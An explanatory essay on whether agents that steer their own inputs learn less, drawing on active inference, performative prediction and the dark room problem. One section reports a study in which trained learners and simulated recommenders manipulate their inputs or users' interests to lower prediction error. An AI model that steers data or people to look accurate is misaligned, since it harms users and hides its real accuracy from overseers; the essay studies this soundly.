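# Whether an agent that controls its own sensory inputs learns less about the world

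## What does it mean to reduce prediction error by acting?

In neuroscience, control engineering and machine learning, an agent is anything that receives inputs from its surroundings and takes actions that change them, such as a bacterium, a person or a robot vacuum cleaner. Prediction is central to many theories of how agents work. In these theories, an agent uses a model of its surroundings to predict what will reach its senses next, and it learns by correcting the model when a prediction fails.

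An agent that can act can also reduce prediction error by changing the thing it predicted until the prediction comes true, instead of correcting the prediction. Someone who predicts that the living room will be dark at nine o'clock can study the household's habits, or can walk over at nine and switch off the light. The prediction is correct either way, but only the person who studied the household has learned anything about it. This raises the question of whether acting tends to replace learning, and if so, when. Neuroscientists, engineers, statisticians and philosophers have all encountered some form of this question, usually without reading each other's work.

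### A cup of tea

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, uses the example of a cup of tea to explain the idea in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. A person expects to be holding a cup in a few seconds but isn't holding one now.

Her inputs are what reaches her through her senses, such as the sight of her hand and the warmth and weight, or lack of them, against her fingers. Her world model is her internal account of what causes those inputs and how her actions change them. It includes the knowledge that cups have weight and that grasping and lifting one will pull on her forearm. The prediction error is the difference between the input she predicted (weight) and the one she received (no weight). She can remove the error by revising her prediction or by picking up the cup.

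Surprisal measures how badly an input fits a model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that input. With logarithms to base 2, an input with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, an input with probability one in a thousand has about 10 bits, and an input that was certain has 0 bits. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) warn that high surprisal does not mean the agent consciously experiences anything, including a feeling of surprise. Because surprisal depends on the model, an empty hand has a higher surprisal for someone who expected tea than for someone who didn't.

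Active inference, a theory that began with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that perception and action both serve to keep surprisal down. An agent can't usually calculate surprisal directly, though. To know how improbable an input is, it would have to add up every possible cause of that input, each weighted by its probability, and Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, point out that this sum is often intractable. The theory therefore has agents reduce a stand-in, variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprisal. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the standard form:

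F = −log P(o) + D( Q(s|o) ‖ P(s|o) )

Here *o* is the input and *s* is the state of the world that caused it. *P* is the agent's model, and *Q* is its beliefs about the state. The first term is the surprisal. The second is the gap between the agent's beliefs and the correct posterior, the beliefs that Bayes' rule would produce from this model and input. The gap (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The posterior is correct only relative to the model, which can be wrong.

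Some invented numbers illustrate the division of labour. Suppose the woman's model gives a 90% chance that she is holding the cup by now, and her sense of touch is right 95% of the time, whether or not the cup is there. She feels no weight. Under her model, that input had a probability of 0.14, so its surprisal is 2.84 bits. If she ignores the evidence and stays 90% confident that she has the cup, her beliefs diverge from the posterior by 1.06 bits, and her free energy is 3.90 bits. If she updates properly, her confidence drops to 32%, the divergence falls to zero, and her free energy falls to 2.84 bits.

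It can fall no further by thought alone, because thinking about the empty hand does not make an empty hand more probable under her model. If she picks up the cup, she receives a different input, to which the same model gave a probability of 0.86, and the surprisal falls to 0.22 bits. Buckley and colleagues explain that, in general, revising beliefs tightens the bound on surprisal without lowering the surprisal itself, which the agent lowers indirectly, by acting. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, likewise divide the formula between the two activities, with perception reducing the divergence and action changing the data.

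All of this assumes that the model *P* is fixed, but it can change over time. If the tea is missing week after week, the woman can come to expect an empty hand, which then stops being improbable without her doing anything. This slow revision of the model is what people ordinarily mean by learning about the world. Steering instead lowers prediction error by changing the thing being predicted. Learning and steering compete because both remove the same errors.

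### Goals as predictions that never update

Reducing prediction error does not by itself explain why an agent would want tea, food or warmth. An agent that cared only about matching its predictions to its inputs could stop expecting tea. Kulveit concedes this to Filan. Without some addition to the basic framework, Kulveit expects an active inference system to explore a little, enough to find out where its inputs come from, and then try to make its environment more predictable.

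Reducing prediction error by acting also requires a fixed prior. A prior is what an agent believes before it sees the evidence. Evidence normally revises a prior, but a fixed prior doesn't change. The usual example is body temperature. A person whose temperature drops to 35 °C receives inputs that don't match her expectation of about 37 °C. If that expectation were an ordinary belief, she would revise it and come to expect 35 °C. Because it is fixed, the error persists until something raises her temperature, such as shivering, putting on a coat or going indoors. The expectation therefore works as a goal. Kulveit thinks "fixed prior" is an unfortunate name, which seems fair, since priors in statistics are meant to be updated.

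Pezzulo and colleagues ground the idea in the fact that an organism survives only within a narrow range of conditions. A fish out of water is in an improbable state for a fish, and it must act to leave that state. On the conventional account of movement, the brain sends commands to the muscles. In active inference, it sends predictions of what the muscles' sensors should report, and reflexes contract the muscles until the sensors' signals match the predictions. Set points for variables such as body temperature work in much the same way, through the body's automatic reflexes. The design resembles a thermostat's, and Pezzulo and colleagues name cybernetics, the mid-century study of self-correcting machines, as one of the theory's roots.

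A few priors fixed by evolution, such as an expected body temperature, may be enough for a person to acquire many other goals through learning. Kulveit guesses that a person learns that she typically wears a sweater outdoors at ten degrees, and that this belief then behaves like a goal of its own. She expects to have the sweater on, so she picks it up on her way out.

An agent that reduces prediction error by acting needs a model that is inaccurate by design. Lundh (2026), in a review of *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the standard textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, quotes its statement that an agent's model "cannot simply mimic external dynamics". An agent that expected only what would happen anyway would drift along with its surroundings, so its model must also specify the conditions it needs. The textbook calls the resulting slant an optimism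 bias.

Buckley and colleagues built about the simplest agent that shows the slant. It lives on a line with a heat source at one point, and the temperature falls with distance from the source. The agent senses the local temperature and how fast it is changing. It starts where the temperature is 20, and its desired temperature is 4. They wrote this desire into the agent's model as a false belief about physics, so the agent expects the temperature around it to drift towards 4 on its own. In the simulation, the agent's temperature changes only when it moves.

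At first the agent could not move. With far more confidence in its senses than in its model, it estimated the local temperature correctly. With equal confidence in both, its estimate settled between the temperature it sensed and its target temperature. Once it could move, the agent with equal confidence in both travelled away from the heat until its sensors read 4. Free energy had already fallen as the estimate settled, and it fell again when the agent moved.

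So the agent finished with inputs that matched its predictions, but its theory of temperature was as false as ever. The agent had no means of revising its theory, so this can't show that steering displaces learning. The simulation does show that steering can remove the errors that would have counted against a false model. An agent that expects to drift to a temperature of 4 and stay there has no prediction errors while it remains at 4.

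### Belief or desire?

Filan raises an old philosophical objection. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, but when a desire doesn't match the world, the world should change. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A theory that treats both beliefs and desires as predictions seems to lose this difference, and with it any way to tell whether the prediction or the world should change.

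Filan extends the example with a photograph of the woman's hand holding the cup, placed next to the real cup. She could make her visual input match her expectation by looking at the photograph, which would obviously be the wrong way to do it. Kulveit replies that a static picture wouldn't fool her, since it wouldn't fit the rest of her world model, but that better fakes do fool people. In the rubber hand experiments, an experimenter hides a person's real hand and strokes it in time with a visible rubber one. People start to treat the rubber hand as their own, and they react when someone attacks it with a knife. Kulveit adds that people might fall into such traps more often if convincing fakes were easier to make. This is a significant concession, because an agent can steer either the world or only its inputs, and prediction error alone doesn't distinguish a real cup from a good enough fake.

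Kulveit agrees that perception and action differ in their direction of fit, but says the difference "doesn't need to be located deep in the brain" and places it at the edge of the body, roughly where light-sensitive cells differ from muscles. Suppose muscles could not contract and only signaled how contracted they were. If somebody else moved your arm, your brain would predict those signals just as it predicts what the eyes will send. If the muscles then gained a little power, a muscle that received the prediction 0.75 and measured 0.6 could close part of the gap itself. Prediction would now produce some action, yet most of the machinery further in could stay as it was.

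This explains well how one mechanism could serve both eyes and hands, but it doesn't settle which predictions should be revised. The woman with the empty hand has working eyes and muscles, so the same mismatch can end with her reaching for the cup or deciding that she isn't having tea after all. In *Perception versus action*, Shea (2013) had already accepted that the computation may be the same in both cases and asked what determines whether an expectation is revised to fit the evidence or stays fixed and drives movement. For example, if an agent expects a certain level of blood sugar and cannot cancel the error by expecting less, it has to eat. Such an expectation is a goal, so the theory still has goals under another name.

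The usual reply is that an expectation produces action when the brain is confident enough in it to override the sensory evidence. But Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) observe in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that this weighting is relative, so giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the senses. A single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it on the mug. The brain would have to stop perceiving the hand until the movement was over. Yet people correct a reach halfway when something knocks it off course, so they plainly still perceive the hand as it moves.

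*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, describes a related problem found by the philosopher Colin Klein. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to resist evidence, or else an afternoon of being thirsty without drinking would refute it and the person would stop looking for water. But it also has to give way as soon as she learns that the water is contaminated.

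Junker and colleagues argue that the literature contains two theories under one name. The older one has only optimistic predictions, and these objections apply directly to it. The newer one ranks plans by expected free energy, a score that combines preferred inputs with expected information gain, and it separates the agent's estimate of the present from its preferences about the future. The agent can therefore believe that its hand is empty and prefer it full. That looks a lot like the classical distinction between beliefs and desires, and some defenders now say so. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on identifying agency in AI systems, holds that the theory explicitly preserves this distinction. Others would rather do without it. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, maintains that it is unnecessary and that desire is itself a kind of inference.

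How an agent stores its goals and beliefs matters more here than what they are called. A goal can stay fixed while beliefs keep tracking the evidence if the two are stored separately, but if they share one place, wanting something will distort the agent's estimate of whether it already has it, as happened with the immobile agent on the line. Kulveit accepts this consequence for people and expects some wishful thinking by default. For example, someone who hopes to meet a friend will more easily mistake a stranger for the friend. Kulveit offers this prediction from the theory as speculation.

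### Three meanings of "learning less"

When people say that an agent which controls its inputs learns less, they can mean any of these:

1. The input carries less information about the world. Even an ideal observer who saw the same inputs could infer less from them about what is out there.
2. The agent's world model ends up less accurate than it would have been if the agent had not steered.
3. The agent has less incentive to learn, because a better model would lower its prediction error by little or nothing.

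It is tempting to treat these as one thing, and they often do travel together. But each can hold without the others.

In a well-heated house, an indoor thermometer that reads 21 °C all winter carries almost no information about the weather. A woman who has lived there for twenty years may still have an excellent model of the local climate, and if she pays the heating bill, she has good reason to keep improving it.

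Before it could move, the agent on the line had the opposite problem. Its sensors reported the local temperature just as accurately when its estimate was wrong as when it was right, but its bias towards its desired temperature distorted that estimate. It also had an incentive to learn, because it had a prediction error it could not eliminate.

Suppose a man's tea arrives every morning at eight. He can see into the kitchen, and everything he believes about it is true. But he already predicts the tea perfectly, so learning how the kettle works would not improve his prediction.

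## How can an agent predict better while learning less?

If the man whose tea arrives every morning at eight arranged the delivery himself, he owes his perfect predictions to steering. The worry about agents that can steer is that they will tend to end up like him, with nothing to gain from learning more. The argument for it has five premises:

1. The agent learns only to lower its prediction error.
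2. Its actions can make its inputs easier to predict.
3. Whatever shapes its behaviour, such as training or evolution, favours actions that have this effect.
4. Once its inputs are easier to predict, a better world model would remove less error than before.
5. Learning costs time, effort or computing power, so the agent learns only if the error it would remove is worth the cost.

If all five hold, an agent that can control its inputs will not learn some things it would have learned if it could only watch. It may still predict as well as an agent that learned those things, or better.

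Premise 1 is false of people, who also learn for pay, for company and for fun. It is also false of any agent with a fixed prior if a good world model would help the agent satisfy that prior. Engineers can make it false of an artificial agent by rewarding the agent for inputs it fails to predict. So the argument applies only to the part of an agent's learning that prediction error drives.

Under Premise 5, an agent decides whether to learn. An agent that updates automatically on every input makes no such decision, so it keeps learning even when it no longer has a reason to. But it can learn only from the inputs it gets, and steering changes those inputs.

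The other premises are easier to judge with numbers.

### Closing the window

Suppose a woman wants to predict the temperature of her room every hour. The average is 20 °C and the variance is 25, so if she always predicts 20, her squared errors average 25 and a typical miss is 5 degrees. She could study what affects the temperature, such as the weather, the sun on the wall and the neighbours' heating. If what she learned explained 84% of the variance, her average squared error would fall from 25 to 4, and a typical miss would be 2 degrees.

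Or she could close the window. Suppose this cuts the variance to 1 and leaves the average unchanged. She still predicts 20 every hour, but now she typically misses by 1 degree. She predicts better than she would have after months of study with the window open, even though she has learned nothing new about the weather.

If the causes still explain 84% of the variation that remains with the window closed, studying them would reduce her squared error by 0.84 instead of 21, so her incentive to learn is 25 times smaller. If she would make the effort only to remove at least 5 units of squared error, she would study the causes with the window open but not with it closed.

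Learning can also give an agent less reason to steer. If she had studied first, closing the window would have reduced her error by only 3.84 (from 4 to 0.16) instead of 24. Suppose the effort of studying counts as 5 on the same scale, and the effort of closing a stiff window counts as 10. Then each is worth doing only if she hasn't already done the other, so which one she does may depend on which she thinks of first.

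The 25-fold fall also depends on how she scores her errors, which is a weakness in premise 4. Active inference uses surprisal, and how much learning reduces surprisal depends on the proportion of the variance it explains. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, explaining 84% of the variance reduces surprisal by an average of 1.32 bits per reading whether the variance started at 25 or at 1, so closing the window doesn't change her incentive to learn. But this calculation overstates the incentive, because it assumes a thermometer that can register ever finer differences. If the thermometer adds random errors with a variance of 1, studying reduces surprisal by 1.19 bits per reading with the window open and 0.39 with it closed, a threefold fall. Premise 4 therefore holds for any agent with imperfect senses, but squared error exaggerates the fall.

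One objection to the example is that the woman did learn what the window does. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) point out in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* that an agent can't minimise its surprisal unless it can predict the consequences of its actions. This puts a condition on premise 2, since an agent can't deliberately control its inputs with a tool whose effects it doesn't know. But the woman only needs to know that the room is steadier with the window shut, which she could have learned by accident. Harder control problems may require much more knowledge.

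An agent that dislikes surprise therefore has a reason to learn where surprises come from and what stops them. Once it finds that closing a window stops them, it no longer has that reason to learn. An agent that enjoyed surprises would also have to learn what the window does, but would then open the window.

### Learning and steering in statistics

Statisticians arrived at the same choice from a different direction. Machine learning usually assumes that a model has no influence on the data it has to predict. But if a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative, and they judge a model by how well it does once its predictions have had their effect:

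PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here PR(θ) is the performative risk, θ is the model, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model, and Risk is the model's average error on a given distribution. The model appears twice on the right side because it makes the predictions and also affects the data it predicts.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, split this quantity into two parts:

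PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

φ is the model already in use. The first term is the error the new model would make on the current data, and lowering it is learning. The bracket is the change in that error once the new model has changed the data, and making it negative is steering. The equation is true by arithmetic because the first and last terms cancel.

In the room example, a new forecasting model that captures the weather and doesn't affect the window scores 4 + 0 = 4. A model that always predicts 20, but whose use somehow leads people to close the window, scores 25 + (1 − 25) = 1, so anyone who looked only at the final score would choose it.

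Steering can even make a false forecast score better than a true one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate performative risk with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. In an example with invented numbers, such a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to the real chance. A forecast of 75% is then exactly right, with an average squared error of 0.1875. But a forecast of 83% has the lowest average squared error, 0.1833, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The error is lower because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

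An honest forecaster would not find this trick. If she starts at 70% and keeps revising her forecast to match what she has just seen, she moves to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a point performatively stable and compare it to an echo chamber, because the data she sees there give her no reason to change her model. To reach 83%, a forecaster has to account for her own influence and exploit it. Premise 3, that something favours steering, is therefore a separate requirement, and an agent that only corrects its mistakes may not meet it.

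Influence over the outcome can also make prediction harder. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. One predicts which patients will die. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. The other predicts which patients will return soon after discharge. A high estimate triggers follow-up care, which keeps the patient at home and makes the prediction wrong. Premise 2 therefore needs the agent's power over its inputs to push them towards what it predicts, or at least towards something simple.

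The readmission model also shows how a model can lose knowledge by working well. Suppose the hospital retrains it on patients who received the follow-up care. In the new data, the frailest patients may rarely come back, but that pattern might not hold for patients who don't get the care.

Many agents have little power over their inputs. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data. They compare a firm that fits its model to existing data with one that also accounts for how its model will change the data. They prove that the second firm's advantage has an upper limit that shrinks with its performative power, so a firm with hardly any power can do little better than it would by fitting its model to existing data.

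Their running example is a video platform. The platform could study its viewers more closely, or it could reward creators for making consistent videos, which would make each video's audience easier to forecast. Competition limits the second option. In their theoretical market, competition between just two firms offering perfect substitutes can leave both with no performative power. Hardt and colleagues also show how to estimate a minimum for a real platform's power from the effect of an item's position on the page. Such an effect would show that the platform can change what people watch, but not that viewers had become more predictable.

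### What a model can learn from people it has changed

The argument so far concerns incentives. Steering might also damage the data, so that even an agent eager to learn would learn less. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. In its setting, an institution trains a model on a sample of people, uses it on them, and retrains it on the same sample after some of them have changed in response. The paper studies how well the retrained model predicts people it has never affected.

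Their theorem makes no assumption about why people respond or in which direction, but it requires that similar models, used on similar data, produce similar new data. The loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) must change smoothly as the data or the model change. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that as the model's settings vary, the loss forms a bowl with a single lowest point. Rodemann and colleagues concede that this last condition is restrictive, and neural networks generally don't meet it.

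Under these conditions they bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the model does on the original population than the best model of its type would. The bound has three terms. Two of them come from having a limited sample, and they shrink as the sample grows. The third comes from people's responses:

L × (r^(T−1) − 1)/(r − 1) × (m/n)^(1/p) × Z

The sample contains *n* people, of whom at most *m* change in any round, and *T* is the number of times the institution trains the model. *L* measures how sharply the loss and the best model respond to changes in the data. *Z* is the greatest possible distance between two people's data, and *p*, which is at least 1, depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. *r* measures how strongly each round of change affects the next. The term is zero after one round of training, because nobody has responded yet. As training repeats,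 it levels off if *r* is below 1, grows steadily if *r* equals 1, and grows exponentially if *r* is above 1.

The fraction *m/n* is important because collecting more data may not reduce it. If 3% of people still respond in a sample ten times as large, *m/n* stays the same, even though an institution normally expects that much more data to produce a more reliable model.

To illustrate the bound, Rodemann and colleagues used German employment records. Job centres would like to predict who will stay unemployed so that they can offer those people training, which then changes who stays unemployed. The sample was 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 of them (3%) had changed in at least one respect. For a model retrained on the changed records, the bound guarantees with 95% probability that the average loss on the whole population is at most 0.3 nats above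 the loss on the training data (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Sampling accounts for 0.01 of that and people's responses for 0.29. A gap of 0.3 nats is large, since a model that gave everybody a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

They also simulated a policy on another 41,585 people, assigning between 1% and 50% of them to training and assuming that training always worked. The guarantee became weaker as the policy helped more people.

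Rodemann and colleagues conclude from this that the more a model affects its data, the less there is to learn from the data. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it only sets an upper bound on the error, and the error can stay the same when the bound rises. The employment data can't show whether the conclusion is right, because records of past predictions are usually unavailable, and they call the exercise a "mere illustration".

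In some cases, changing more people clearly teaches more. A doctor who runs a randomised trial changes the treatment of half her patients and learns far more about the drug than she would by watching. She knows whom she changed and how, whereas the theorem covers an institution that doesn't know how people will respond. Rodemann and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that the institution keep the first model, which learned from people before anybody had responded, and use the later rounds to estimate how strongly a new population will react. The changed sample is therefore good evidence about the effects of the institution's own actions, though it is poor evidence about what people would have done anyway.

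### A maze that changes under the agent's feet

The woman could either study the temperature or hold it steady. An agent often does some of both, and its surroundings adapt while it learns. Bruineberg and colleagues simulated this with an agent in a maze of 8 by 8 squares, each with either a high or a low probability of being open. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and expects to reach the top left corner without stepping on closed squares. It always knows where it is, but it can see only whether the square it is standing on is open. Each trial lasts 16 moves, and the agent plans one move ahead.

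In a maze that stays the same, the agent learns. On the first trial it knows nothing, so it heads straight for its target, even across closed squares, and then explores nearby. On the second trial it avoids the closed squares it has found. By the third it knows the shortest open route, though it still makes detours to check squares it is unsure about. From the fourth trial on it keeps to the route.

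Bruineberg and colleagues then changed the maze so that each time the agent steps on a square, that square becomes more likely to be open, much as people who cut across a lawn gradually wear a path into it. Biologists call it niche construction when organisms reshape their surroundings to suit themselves.

The agent's beliefs and the maze both work by counting. Suppose the agent begins with a count of one "open" and one "closed" for some square, so that it gives an even chance to each. After it finds the square closed once, its estimate that the square is open drops to 33%. With initial counts of 100 and 100, the same experience moves the estimate only to 49.8%. The ground can be soft or hard in the same way. A square with counts of one open and three closed is open 25% of the time, and four visits raise that to 62.5%. If the counts start at 25 and 75, four visits raise it only to about 28%.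 (These starting counts are invented.)

An agent learns when it changes more easily than the maze it is in. If the maze changes more easily, the agent walks where it expected to walk until the maze fits its expectations. Bruineberg and colleagues compare an agent with preferences to a crooked scientist, who expects a particular result and changes the world until the result appears.

This supports premise 2, since an agent can reach a good fit with its surroundings while learning hardly anything about how they were originally. It is weaker evidence that steering displaces learning, because the researchers set the flexibility of both the agent and its surroundings in advance. A rigid agent in the simulation learns less because its initial counts are high, not because it has found something easier to do.

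The path-maker also complicates the idea that a steering agent must end up with a worse world model. In the simulation by Buckley and colleagues, the agent near the heat source kept a false theory of temperature even after its predictions came true. But the path-maker's belief that its route is open becomes true, because walking the route opens it. The path-maker may still know very little about the squares it never visited.

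### Learners that change their own data

None of this shows that an ordinary learning algorithm would discover steering by itself, and there is good reason to think many wouldn't. After each prediction, training adjusts a standard predictive model to reduce its error on that prediction. It doesn't reward the model for making the next input easier to predict. This is the most serious objection to premise 3. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested it.

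In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the correct estimate for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. A learner that keeps predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the first. Its total error falls to about 1.25, even though its estimate of the second number is worse.

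Krueger and colleagues first trained learners by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of making small corrections after each error. These learners passed the test even though they had an incentive to steer. Each correction pushed the second prediction back towards zero and didn't account for the benefit on the following step.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side. At regular intervals, the method compares their errors, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as how fast each one learns. A learner whose second prediction is above 0.5 now looks like a better predictor because its first number has stopped varying, so the method copies it. With this addition, learners could fail at high rates. The researchers had kept the score that the learners were supposed to improve and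 added only a selection step that could detect the delayed benefits of steering.

A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous choice. Cooperating increases the reward in the next round, but defecting gives a larger reward in the current one. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only the current reward, so it should always have defected. Some learning methods cooperated anyway, so instructing an agent to ignore future rewards is evidently not enough to make it short-sighted. Q-learning, a common method in which an agent estimates the value of each action, was among those that sometimes cooperated.

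Their last experiment simulated a recommender system, which predicts what users will click. Showing users an item changed their interests, and poor recommendations could drive users away. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so some change was inevitable, but population-based training made the users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Even when two recommenders performed equally well, the one trained that way had changed its user base more.

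Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its surroundings more predictable, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. This worked in the two small tests but did not work well in the simulated recommender.

Premise 3 is therefore false of some learners and true of others, and the learner's update rule alone doesn't determine which. The people who run a recommender can supply the missing selection step. Hardt and colleagues count A/B testing among the ways to choose a model by the data it will produce. In A/B testing, a firm tries rival versions on different users and keeps the better one. If the firm keeps whichever version predicts best after a few weeks of use, it may be choosing the one that made its users easiest to predict, even though no version took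 its effect on users into account.

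## Would an agent that avoids surprise stay in a dark room?

An agent that fully controlled its sensory inputs could leave itself with nothing to learn. It could stay in a dark, silent room and correctly predict darkness and silence until it starved. Animals don't do this, so either they don't minimise surprisal or staying in a dark room isn't the way to minimise it. Critics of active inference call this the dark room problem.

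Thornton, Friston and Clark set out the dark-room problem in 2012 as a conversation between a theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the theorist, asks where an agent's probabilities come from. Suppose you go to a football match and find the players running around the edge of the pitch. If you decide that this is an athletics meeting, you will stop being surprised, but you were surprised only because you had expected football. If an agent's expectations are only a tally of how often each input arrives, it should go to the dark room and stay there. If its expectations can be anything, then for any behaviour there is a set of expectations that makes it unsurprising, and the theory is true by definition.

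In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) divides the dark-room problem into three complaints. Answering one can easily make another worse. The first is that avoiding surprise seems to mean avoiding all stimulation. The second is that even an agent with richer expectations would not play, explore or take advantage of good luck. Sims quotes Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be an improbable state for her. The third, from Thornton, is that the theory may have no empirical content.

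### Expecting something better

Friston, the physicist in the conversation, replies that the argument confuses how much the inputs vary with their average surprisal under the agent's own model. Variation is lowest in a dark room, but the theory is about average surprisal. An input that never changes can still be improbable under the agent's model, and then the agent should leave.

The reply works only if the agent's priors are fixed, since an agent that learned from each hour in the dark would soon expect more darkness. Friston thinks evolution supplies these priors. Some animals live in caves and have models suited to caves, but humans don't. Friston admits that this argument is circular ("Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist") and compares it to natural selection, which also sounds circular when stated briefly. Clark is sympathetic but worries that a principle compatible with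 viruses, cave beetles and people will explain rather little about any of them.

In 2020 the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the problem, and two groups replied. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defended fixed priors in *Controlled Optimism*. They argue that some of an agent's optimistic predictions, such as normal blood sugar, are inborn, while others come from habit or from other people. Each prediction has a precision, meaning the confidence the brain places in it. In a hunger striker, a political ideal temporarily has more precision than the body's expectation of food. A child who thinks of herself as a maths whiz and then does badly may lower her expectations, which turns a goal back into an ordinary belief.

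In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip that supplies the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body expects. An agent that avoids surprise should be happy to stay there, yet most people would want to leave. One could explain this by adding more optimistic predictions, about seeing friends or going on hikes. But an ascetic would be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation instead, and we can tell which predictions are optimistic for someone only if we know what she wants. Sun and Firestone conclude that such predictions tacitly reintroduce desires into the theory.

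A furnished room that meets the agent's expectations is a bigger problem for an account of learning than a dark room. A fixed prior drives an agent out of the dark, but only as far as the nearest place that satisfies that prior. Once there, the agent keeps sensing what it expects, so it has little left to learn from.

Pessimistic predictions raise a different problem. Suppose you are going out and predict that you will drink too much. If predictions cause the actions that fulfil them, this one should make you drink. Your friends, having heard it, should buy you another round to reduce their own prediction errors. In fact, people who make such predictions often bring less cash or ask a friend to keep an eye on them. The newer version of active inference can explain this, because it lets you believe that you will drink too much and prefer not to. Van de Cruys and colleagues instead hold that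 goals and beliefs are essentially the same kind of state, and that the agent's model itself includes expectations about when to act and when to update.

They also argue that the theory is testable. Once a researcher has specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else must follow from reducing long-term prediction error. This seems right, but only if the researcher writes down the expectations before watching the behaviour. Sun and Firestone compare adding expectations afterwards to behaviourism, which started from one elegant principle, reinforcement, and then needed a new self-reinforcing activity for everything it couldn't explain.

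One could also give up the idea that a single principle, avoiding surprise, explains all behaviour. Sims describes a mixed theory in which some behaviour comes from habits reinforced by reward, without any model of the world. Such an agent leaves the dark room because leaving has been rewarded before. This answers all three complaints, but few defenders want it, since the theory's main attraction was that it unified perception and action. When they develop the idea, they tend to have the predictive model determine when habits take over, and Sims points out that this makes avoiding surprise the governing principle again.

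Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, doubts that a brain relying on prediction errors could work fast enough. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the brain must guess again and again. If the signal carries the full difference between the expected scene and the elephant, it needs as much capacity as a picture of the elephant would, so the brain might as well have sent the picture. Klein accepts that error signals work well for some jobs, such as controlling movement, but an animal that is hungry or facing a lion has little time for repeated guesses.

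Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, trace the paradox to the assumption, which most others in the debate share, that agents should have accurate models of the world. They explored this with a simulated agent. An agent whose model is biased towards what it needs, like the one that expected the temperature to drift to 4, will not stay in a room that doesn't meet those needs. This solves the dark room problem coherently but sacrifices accuracy, which partly supports the worry that such an agent learns less about the world.

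### Scoring a plan for what it would teach

The other group of defenders relied on curiosity. According to Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, an agent that minimises surprise over the long term has to find out about the world first, even if finding out is surprising. It should therefore choose plans by their expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give the most common form of the score:

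G(π) = −E[ ln P̃(o) ] − E[ D( Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s|π) ) ]

Here π is a plan and *o* is an input it might produce. P̃(o) is the preferred probability of that input, which is high for inputs the agent wants. Q(s|π) is the agent's belief about the state of the world *s* under the plan before receiving the input, and Q(s|o) is its belief afterwards. E is an average over the inputs the agent predicts, and *D* is the same divergence as before. The first term is the expected surprisal of the inputs under P̃. The second is the expected information gain. The agent subtracts this gain, and lower scores are better, so a plan's score improves when the agent expects to learn from it.

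The two terms compete in this invented example. An agent sits in a dark room with one object, which is equally likely to be a chair or a table. It can stay in the dark or turn on the light. Its preferred probabilities are 0.6 for darkness and 0.2 each for seeing a chair and seeing a table.

- If it stays, it will certainly receive darkness. The surprisal is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats, and it learns nothing, so the score is 0.51.
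- If it looks, it will see an object with a preferred probability of 0.2 whichever object is there. The surprisal is 1.61 nats. It also settles a fifty-fifty question, which is worth 0.69 nats, so the score is 0.92.

The agent stays in the dark. If it preferred all three inputs equally, it would turn on the light, because looking would score lower (1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41) than staying (1.10).

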